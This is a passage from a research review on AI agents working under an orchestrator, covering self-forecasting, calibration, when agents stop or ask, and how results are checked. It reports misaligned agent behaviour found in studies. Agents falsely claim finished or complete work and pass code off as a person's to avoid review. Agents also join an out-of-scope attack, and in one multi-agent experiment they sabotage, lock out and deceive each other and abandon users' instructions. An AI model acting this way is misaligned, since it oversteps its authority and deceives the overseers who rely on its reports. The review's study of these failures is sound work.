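All three models predicted success slightly better before seeing the solution than after a standard review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the problem's difficulty. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on a setting's exact name, which the agent couldn't look up. After seeing a neat solution, the reviewing agent gave 82%, but the solution failed.

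The intervals are too wide to confirm that earlier estimates are better. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, 100 tasks are too few to distinguish a useful forecaster from one that guesses. An orchestrator that keeps records of its own workers will face the same problem and will usually need several hundred results before it can rely on small differences in AUROC.

The researchers also asked for estimates when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Between the 25% and 75% points, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Claude's last estimate was 10 points below its actual success rate.

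Confidence fell by similar amounts whether or not the solution later worked, so the growing doubt was not a useful warning. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes. An orchestrator that stopped every run in which confidence dropped sharply would have discarded successful runs as often as failed ones.

Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in the Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. The difference may come from who judged the work. Barkan and colleagues had the models rate their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent examine the partial work and asked it about signs of confusion. Neither study tests this explanation.

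### What a search for bugs adds

Looking for bugs made the estimates less overconfident for all three models. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The share of failed solutions that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%.

One solution that failed had changed a single line to add a missing identifier to a book catalogue. The change looked right to the standard reviewer, which gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

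A reviewer that always lowers its estimate will look better calibrated on difficult tasks, even if it finds nothing. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on good and bad solutions:

| Model | Fall on successful solutions | Fall on failed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

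GPT's forecasts all became more pessimistic. Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction, worked better for GPT than the bug search did. It fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and results, then uses that curve to correct each stated chance. It reduced the calibration error of GPT's standard reviews to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search.

Platt scaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. Since GPT's standard reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58, most of the corrected estimates were probably close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%. They would be well calibrated but not much help in deciding which solutions to accept.

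For Gemini and Claude, searching for bugs seems to have provided information that a correction couldn't recover, but neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and *p* = 0.09).

The search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for a standard review, because the reviewer took nearly twice as many steps. That adds $290 for 1,000 subtasks. An orchestrator with enough past results could try the correction first, since it costs almost nothing, and use the search where missing a specific bug would have serious consequences.

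Asking a different model for an estimate isn't an easy solution either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. In a small test of 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's solutions higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Both models were overconfident about their own solutions and each other's.

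### Why some models seem to underrate themselves

These results appear to conflict with MarketBench, where three GPT models underestimated their chances of success. Both studies tested similar models, so their forecasts before the work can be compared. MarketBench took its tasks from the easier SWE-bench Lite.

| Model | SWE-bench Lite: stated | SWE-bench Lite: actual | SWE-bench Pro: stated | SWE-bench Pro: actual |
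|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version on Pro) | 63% | 81% | 70% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 81% | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 64% | 27% |

The models' success rates were 46 to 59 points lower on SWE-bench Pro, but their estimates of their chances of success changed by no more than 13 points, and two of the estimates rose. If a model's estimate is about two thirds whatever the task, it will be too low on an easy test and too high on a hard one.

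Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models the same kind of prompt on two tests of command-line work. The small model Tmax-9B succeeded 55% of the time on the easier test and 32% on the harder one. Its overconfidence rose only from 22 to 24 points, so its stated chance of success must have fallen almost as much as its success rate. The other two models' overconfidence rose only two or three points. Models can therefore largely adjust for difficulty, at least when the prompt and tools stay the same.

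The two coding studies used different prompts. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a description of the problem and asked about a single attempt, while Kaddour and colleagues let an agent explore the code before it answered. A model may be more cautious about code it can't see, but nobody has tested the two prompts on the same tasks.

The execution environment may matter even more, since the models in MarketBench had testing tools that the prompt didn't mention. GPT-5.2 forecast an average success rate of 63% across all the tasks. In a set of 50 tasks, it solved 37 (74%) with those tools and 24 (48%) without them, so the same forecast would look underconfident with the tools and overconfident without them.

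Faults in a test can also make an agent look overconfident, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong if the answer key has an error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed 24 of the 50 tasks from a customer service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them, and calibration improved noticeably.

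The most likely explanation is that the tasks were easier and the tools better than the models predicted, and that the models themselves differ. Gemini was overconfident in both studies, so the setting can't explain everything. An orchestrator that applies a rule such as "subtract 20 points" may therefore improve the forecasts for one kind of subtask and make them worse for another.

### Results from newer models

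Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks. It had not on GAIA, a test of web research and other multi-step questions, where some of the most recent models discriminated less well than older ones.

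This result is less encouraging than the better calibration suggests, because an orchestrator can learn a worker's average success rate from its own records.

In experiments published in October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues compared GLM-5.2, a leading open model, with two small models that can run on a personal computer. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier test, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. Its Brier score was 0.21, while the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40.

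GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of completing one task from the harder test. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. In a team that mixed the two, an orchestrator that relied on these predictions and chose the cheaper model would have assigned the task to Qwen3.5-9B.

Agents can also misjudge how long they need. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tasks from 18 benchmarks. The agents mostly overestimated how long they would take, whereas people tend to underestimate. The agents' estimates of how long a completed task had taken depended heavily on time cues in the record of the work. Removing those cues more than doubled the typical error for Sol and Astra, and nearly doubled it for Fable. An orchestrator that needs accurate times should measure them with a clock.

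### Training agents to forecast

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to forecast its own success in a text-based game about household tasks. The model attempted each task six times and stated its chance of success at every step. After each attempt, it received a reward for each forecast, calculated with the quadratic scoring rule, and a reward for completing the task. Four versions of the training added different terms to keep the forecasts from bunching together or to give successes and failures equal weight.

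Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.04 and 0.05. Much of this came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because the failed attempts were longer as well as more common. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have a Brier score of

0.057 × (1 − 0.057) ≈ 0.054,

which is about as good as the worst of the trained versions and not much worse than the best.

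But the model also learned something more useful than the average. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest stated confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The model still completed about 20% of its tasks, so its forecasts improved without lowering its completion rate.

Training mainly helped the model recognise difficult tasks sooner. Before training, it could already rank tasks fairly well after seeing the results of a few actions. After training, it could do so to some extent at the first step, before any feedback, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. This helps an orchestrator that has to assign subtasks before anyone starts them.

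The training did not clearly help the model tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, an ability an orchestrator would need to stop a failing worker. In a second game, this ability improved in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

Hathidara trained a separate model for each game, so the results don't show whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar work. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, also improved, but only from 0.70 to 0.73 on a similar measure of discrimination. A current coding agent might gain more or less from the same training, so a developer would have to test it on subtasks left out of the training.

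## When agents take on work they cannot do safely

A worker that overestimates its chance of success will accept some subtasks it should have declined. A failed edit to a copy of the code wastes a few tokens, but a failure in the script that converts live login sessions could lock out every customer. A worker should therefore require a higher chance of success before accepting a subtask whose failure would do more harm.

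### How high the chance of success has to be

Suppose a success gains *G* and a failure loses *L*. If a worker's chance of success is *p*, accepting the subtask is worth, on average,

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive only if

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Barkan and colleagues offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for a success and lost them $1 for a failure, so the break-even chance of success was 50%. If a success gains 1 unit and a failure loses 9, the break-even chance is 90%.

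An agent that claims a 92% chance of success would accept this subtask, expecting to gain 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.2 units. If it actually succeeds 70% of the time, it loses 2 units on average (0.70 − 0.30 × 9 = −2). The same overconfidence wouldn't change the decision on one of Barkan and colleagues' contracts, because 92% and 70% are both above 50%.

Showing that a worker meets a high threshold is hard. A worker needs 29 successes in a row before you can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 90%. Reducing the loss from failure may be easier. If success gains 1 unit and a backup cuts the loss from 9 units to 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 50%, and the worker that succeeds 70% of the time now gains 0.4 units on average.

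The worker can also ask a question first. If the answer would reveal whether the attempt will fail, asking is better than going straight ahead whenever asking uses up less value than (1 − *p*)*L*. For the agent that claims 92%, that limit is 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 units, so even on its own optimistic estimate, it should be willing to give up almost three quarters of the subtask's value for the answer.

### Lacking skill, authority or information

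An agent may be unable to do a subtask safely because it lacks the necessary skill or authority, or the information to see the danger. The table shows how each gap might appear when a worker takes on the conversion script.

| What the worker lacks | What goes wrong | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The script corrupts some of the sessions | Results on similar work, or a trial on a copy of the database |
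| Authority | The script is correct, but the worker runs it on the live database without permission | The permissions the worker received and a log of what it tried to do |
| Information | The worker has permission and a correct script, but doesn't know that a sale is on and customers will lose their baskets | A comparison with the same worker when it knows about the sale |

Agents tend to be overconfident about their own success, but this is evidence only about how well they judge their skill. A worker that accurately forecasts its chance of success can still make a bad decision if it lacks information, because a worker that doesn't know about the sale will underestimate the harm from a failure.

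It isn't always obvious which fault caused a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often agents broke the rules in a customer service test, separately from how confident they were. Some rules were about authority, such as verifying a customer's identity and making no unauthorised changes. But the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which looks more like a lack of skill. The most recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

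Agents can also exceed their authority knowingly. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they had recognised that it was out of scope. The incident does not show that they misjudged their own skill.

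### Whether agents notice that they should stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. An agent could complete one task in each pair. The other was the same except for one change, such as a missing tool or a contradiction in the instructions, that meant the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

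The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and the average was 45.7%. The results depended on why the agent should have stopped:

| Reason to stop | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|
| A tool is missing or fails | 61% |
| The consequences would be too serious | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or conflicting | 40% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |

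Agents were better at noticing a missing tool than a missing fact, perhaps because they can check a request against their list of tools but have no list of the facts they need. None of these categories covers an agent that has the right tools but would still get the task wrong, so the results add little to the evidence about agents misjudging their own skill.

In runs where agents should have stopped, they stopped and said so 59.9% of the time. In 19.7% of these runs, they went ahead. In 17.8%, they didn't take the harmful action but didn't refuse or ask either, which is safe but gives an orchestrator no reason to reassign the subtask. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back. This is the most dangerous result, because an orchestrator that accepts the claim won't look for the damage.

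Some agents failed because they did things in the wrong order. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output, so more information would not have prevented them.

### Whether agents are more careful when failure costs more

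If agents followed the acceptance rule, they would act less often when a mistake would be more serious. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, based on real incidents in running software. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction, which differed in how clearly they stated the action and the target, and in whether the action affected a small, contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread.

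One study tested five combinations of model and coding agent, mostly with small models, and let the agents act without approval. The agents acted about as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), and no combination explicitly refused more than 2.5% of the time. Only the wording of the instruction indicated the danger, so a clearer warning might have had more effect. But Liu and colleagues also found little difference between riskier and safer tasks with larger models. When agents should have stopped, they refused 63.0% of tasks that would have changed something and 62.0% of those that only asked for a report.

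An unclear target made a much bigger difference. When the instruction identified one target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. When several targets fitted the description, that share fell to 8.6%, because agents usually guessed.

The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

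### Limits that nobody stated

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an instruction leaves something out. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an unclear or missing goal, context or limit. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that run a model in a loop with tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows four of the versions.

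| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |

Agents almost always broke the limits when they didn't know about them, but the same agents almost always respected the limits when they did, so the problem is a lack of information rather than defiance. The test is also harsh, because it scores agents on rules they never saw and, by design, gives them tools that break those rules. It would be fairer to expect agents to ask before using something that might be off limits, but they rarely did.

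Huang and colleagues estimate what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had received all the missing information. The share of runs that respected the limits would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4% when the limits were missing, while the share of finished tasks would have risen from 13.8% to 38.0% when the goal was missing. A missing goal often stops the work, so the agent has to ask, but an agent can keep working when a limit is missing.

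In a team, another agent may already have supplied the missing fact. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that edited a shared food order or hotel booking for different users. When an agent finalised the order or booking, a teammate had already sent it the relevant request in 94% to 99% of cases. But the request was in the agent's context only 47% to 67% of the time. Agents honoured 56% to 68% of the requests that were in their context, compared with 19% to 36% of those that weren't.

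A simple program that blocked the final step until the agent had read all its messages recovered 73.1% of the failed cases with Claude Opus 5. An orchestrator could apply the same rule to any irreversible step.

### Asking for help and handing work back

An agent that asks about everything is safe but not much use. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, therefore gives coding agents a score that penalises both silent guessing and unnecessary questions. Each task contains obstacles, such as a missing or contradictory requirement, that the agent discovers only as it works. The score combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that are about a real obstacle, with recall, the share of obstacles that it asks about:

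score = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five obstacles and an agent asks ten questions, four of them about different obstacles. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its score is 0.53. Asking ten more questions, all pointless, would lower the score to 0.32.

The models tested were poor at deciding when to ask, but training can improve this. After reinforcement learning with a reward based on the score, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in areas it had not been trained on.

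The harness also affects how often a model asks questions. Ji and colleagues found that the same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, but only 10.5% in the coding agent OpenCode. They suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking.

An agent can also pass the work to a stronger agent. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a model estimates its chance of success while writing an answer and hands over if the estimate falls below a threshold that changes as the work proceeds. In a first test, a small coding model could hand over to a larger one from the same family. This gave better results at the same cost than deciding whether to hand over after the small model had finished its answer. Both models were very small by current standards (1.5 and 7 billion parameters).

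Wang and Shu built a system of three GPT-4 agents, which handed over 218 of 700 tasks, including 10.5% of the easy ones and 41.5% of the hard ones. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% when the agents had to keep every task. A confidence threshold of 50% worked best. Accuracy was 78.1% at a threshold of 30%, where agents keep more tasks, and 79.6% at 70%, where they hand over more. But wrong answers did no damage in this test, so a subtask like the conversion script would need a much higher threshold.

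### Unsafe requests from a teammate

Most of these experiments test agents working alone, but Wu and colleagues put 18 models into small teams in which one teammate follows a script and causes a problem. In some of the 240 tasks, the teammate repeatedly urges the model to take a shortcut that could cause harm. In others, the teammate has a decisive fact but doesn't realise it matters, or the team needs something done that is nobody's job. The table shows how often seven of the models did the right thing.

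| Model | Refused the unsafe shortcut | Found out the missing fact | Took on the work nobody owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93% | 92% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 74% | 54% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94% | 24% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94% | 67% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 59% | 9% | 0% |

It is encouraging that the leading models nearly always refused, but the danger was fairly easy to see because a teammate kept pressing for a shortcut. Grok 4.7 refused 94% of the time but discovered the missing fact only 24% of the time, so a model that resists an obvious danger may still miss one it has to ask about.

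Wu and colleagues also scored each model only on tasks that it could solve alone when given all the facts. This is a sensible way to isolate teamwork, but it excludes every case in which an agent accepts work beyond its skill.

Very little direct evidence exists about agents that take over hazardous subtasks from their teammates. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests agents with different roles in a simulated company, describes a developer agent that did part of the quality-assurance agent's work before handing it over. This behaviour is relevant, but the work was not hazardous.

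No published test seems to measure the whole decision. A test that did would need a team with a shared list of subtasks, some of them dangerous for particular workers. The researchers would have to know each worker's real success rate, its permissions and how much harm a failure would cause. They could then record which subtasks each worker claimed, declined or asked about, and repeat the test with the danger stated openly. Until someone runs such a test, results from single agents are the best guide, though they may not carry over to teams.

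### Three agents with incompatible assignments

Agents can also do harm when each has a reasonable assignment but the assignments conflict. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic started three copies of a model on separate virtual machines. A Python program ran on a fourth machine, and Anthropic asked each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

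All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents. They interfered with each other's programs and access to the machine, and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended, though some conflicts never did. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a solution.

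| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some cases by force and then a truce |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% by truce, in some cases after force |

The 98% figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some of them, a Mythos 5 agent locked the others out and later undid the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating and can be quicker to use force.

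A truce can also exceed the agents' authority. In many episodes that ended well, the agents removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions, though only the users had the right to agree to that. One agent also looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

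These conflicts began because the agents lacked information about each other's assignments, not because they lacked skill. The conflicts got worse because the agents had enough control over the machine to do things nobody had authorised. An orchestrator could prevent such conflicts by putting the program on a shared list as a single subtask, so that only one agent could claim it.

### Declining work that an agent could do

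Agents also lose value when they are too cautious. If a success gains 1 unit and a failure loses only 0.1, accepting a task is worthwhile on average when the chance of success is above about 9%. A worker that declines a task with a 60% chance of success gives up an average of 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.56 units.

Agents may also avoid work for reasons unrelated to safety. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that choose easy tasks and leave demanding ones to others when resources are tight. Cursor's agents also avoided difficult tasks when they could choose freely. Claude Haiku 5.5 took on only 5% of the unowned work in Wu and colleagues' test, so it would be a poor choice for a team that relies on workers to notice what needs doing.

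Two models in AgentAbstain had almost the same overall score but made different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and stopped on 65.4% of those it shouldn't have. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%.

Whether Gemini or Opus is better depends on how common dangerous subtasks are. Suppose each correct action gains 1 unit and each failure to stop loses 9. If 5 of every 100 subtasks are dangerous, Gemini gains about 70 units and Opus gains about 63. If 50 are dangerous, Gemini loses about 110 and Opus loses about 56. These totals understate both models' performance, because AgentAbstain also counts a silent halt as a failure to stop, although it does no damage.

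In the login job, the bolder model would therefore suit edits on separate copies of the code, where most subtasks are safe and mistakes do little harm. The more cautious model is a better choice for work on the live database, even if it sometimes hands back a subtask it could have done.

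## Checking results and reassigning failed subtasks

A worker that should have declined a subtask may do it badly and report it as finished, so the orchestrator needs better evidence than the worker's report before it accepts a result. It also needs a plan for the results it rejects.

### Four checks, cheapest first

An orchestrator can check work in four ways:

1. **Acceptance test.** A program runs the test in the subtask's specification. For the billing program in the login job, it compares the 200 test invoices with the current ones.
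2. **Independent review.** An agent that didn't do the work compares the result with the specification and looks for faults the test can't detect, such as a password written into the code.
3. **Test of the assembled whole.** A program logs in to the web shop and checks that the other three services accept the session.
4. **Human approval.** A person decides whether to go ahead with a step that nobody can undo.

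Running the acceptance test before the review saves money, because there is no point in paying to review a billing program that gets the invoices wrong. The orchestrator should run the test itself instead of asking the worker for the result. Parts that pass both checks still need to be tested together because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, accidents can come from interactions between components that all work as designed.

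Few subtasks need all four checks:

| Subtask | Acceptance test | Independent review | Test of the whole | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the notes on the new library | No program can test this | Yes, since every worker relies on the summary | No | No |
| Edit the admin panel on a separate copy | Yes | Only if the tests cover little | Yes | No |
| Edit the billing program | Yes | Yes, since wrong invoices are costly | Yes | Before the first real invoices go out |
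| Convert the live sessions | Yes, on a copy | Yes | Yes, on a copy | Yes |

A reviewer needs specific criteria because, according to Anthropic, one told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. Better instructions help but may not be enough. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 12.1% of known errors, such as contradictory numbers, with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that emphasised verification.

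### Agents that report unfinished work as finished

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report published with its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists several examples of this problem. Claude said it had tested some work from end to end when it hadn't, reported that a production release was healthy without checking it enough, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

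These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The consultancy Digital Applied, in *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), cites the same card's finding that 4.6% of the new model's summaries of its code were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is a large improvement on one test, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

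Independent researchers found much higher rates on long reviews. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for tasks such as checking a billing service for security faults. All the files fitted in each model's context. The researchers checked the tool-call records to see which files an agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

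Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agents explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
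| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% |

Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but they at least warned the user to look further.

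In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents increased the number of complete reviews but didn't make the reports more honest. When a review was still incomplete, the final report failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One possible reason is that an orchestrator repeats what its workers report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

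These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because the researchers designed the tasks to require unusually thorough reading and developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. The method is still useful, because an orchestrator can compare a worker's list of files with the record of its tool calls without relying on a model's judgment.

### When someone can check the database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of a customer service test by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one kind of failure, an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Such false claims made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. Because most runs succeeded, these failures were about 6% of all runs.

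On telephone support tasks, false claims made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer could check the system's state independently, for example by looking at the phone. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, though the telephone tasks differed in other ways.

Advani also used five language models to judge from the records whether the agent had succeeded. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even with the full task requirements. They tended to rate a run as successful if it ended with a confident message. A simple statistical program that counted words and phrases reached 0.83 on new tasks. It could help decide which runs to inspect first, but checking the database for the refund is more reliable than either method.

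### Three groups of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of team failures. Human experts studied 150 traces, full records of a team's run, and sorted the problems into 14 kinds of failure. The experts agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). OpenAI's o1 model then used this scheme, called MAST, to label 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

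| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | About 44% | An agent disobeys the specification or repeats a step |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent ignores what another tells it, or doesn't ask for clarification |
| Task verification | About 24% | The team stops too early or checks its output badly |

Better checking could help more than the last figure suggests, since a good check can also reveal that a worker disobeyed its specification. Many of the systems had a reviewer, but it often checked only superficial things, such as whether the code compiled. When the researchers added to one system a check against the overall goal, its success rate rose by 15.6%.

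A model labelled most of these traces, and the teams used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact shares may not apply to current systems. Later work has found some of the same failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of forecasting agents in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

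In the systems studied for MAST, the agents also shared an orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, no longer arise in this setting, but new ones do, such as a team never discovering that one of its members has the ability it needs. In both settings, a lead agent can delegate a subtask and then fail to use the result.

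### Why a copy of the worker is a weak reviewer

Copies of a model are trained on the same data, so they tend to have the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose the old login library measures a session's lifetime in seconds and the new one uses milliseconds. If the worker uses the wrong unit because the model never learned the difference, a reviewer running on the same model will probably miss the error.

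Using a different model to check results is only a partial solution, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer or architecture, and also when both are more accurate. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three wrong options.

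A reviewer may also repeat the worker's errors because it has read the worker's reasoning and accepted it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output, yet corrected identical errors when they appeared to come from someone else. Starting the review in a fresh session might therefore help.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 documents and pieces of code, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Reviewing in a fresh session was hardly better than reviewing in the original one, and the difference could easily be chance. A single review by GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than one by Claude in a fresh session, but the two models found partly different errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different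 model found 56.7%.

This pairing did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The evidence is fairly weak because the raw output of the Claude reviews no longer exists and Song had to exclude one set of them.

Even the better pair missed 43% of the errors, so it's worth putting more effort into tests that don't depend on a model's understanding. The invoice comparison is one such test, because its correct answers come from the old billing program. A test written by the orchestrator is less independent, since it may repeat a misunderstanding in the specification.

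### One lying source and one overlooked fact

An orchestrator also has to decide how much to trust workers whose reports it can't check. In two experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic found that models can trust other agents too much or listen to them too little.

In one experiment, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict honest reports, but nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Newer models were generally better at working out which scout to ignore.

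In the other experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while only one agent knew each of the decisive facts for the right one. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because they didn't share or use what they knew.

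Making agents more suspicious in general would help with the first problem and worsen the second. It seems better for an orchestrator to collect the facts behind each report instead of counting votes. Suppose three workers say the new library accepts all existing sessions, but the billing worker says it rejects those older than 30 days. The orchestrator can settle the question by testing one old session, rather than dismissing the billing worker because it is outnumbered or believing it because its report is specific.

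### How much a check and a retry can help

The job with eight subtasks, each with a 95% chance of success, succeeded about 66% of the time without checks and 94% with one retry and a check that catches 90% of failures. If the check catches only 80%, each subtask succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988,

and the whole job succeeds with probability 0.988⁸ ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

These figures give every retry a fresh 95% chance. If a fraction *r* of the failures instead have a cause that the retry is certain to repeat, each subtask succeeds with probability

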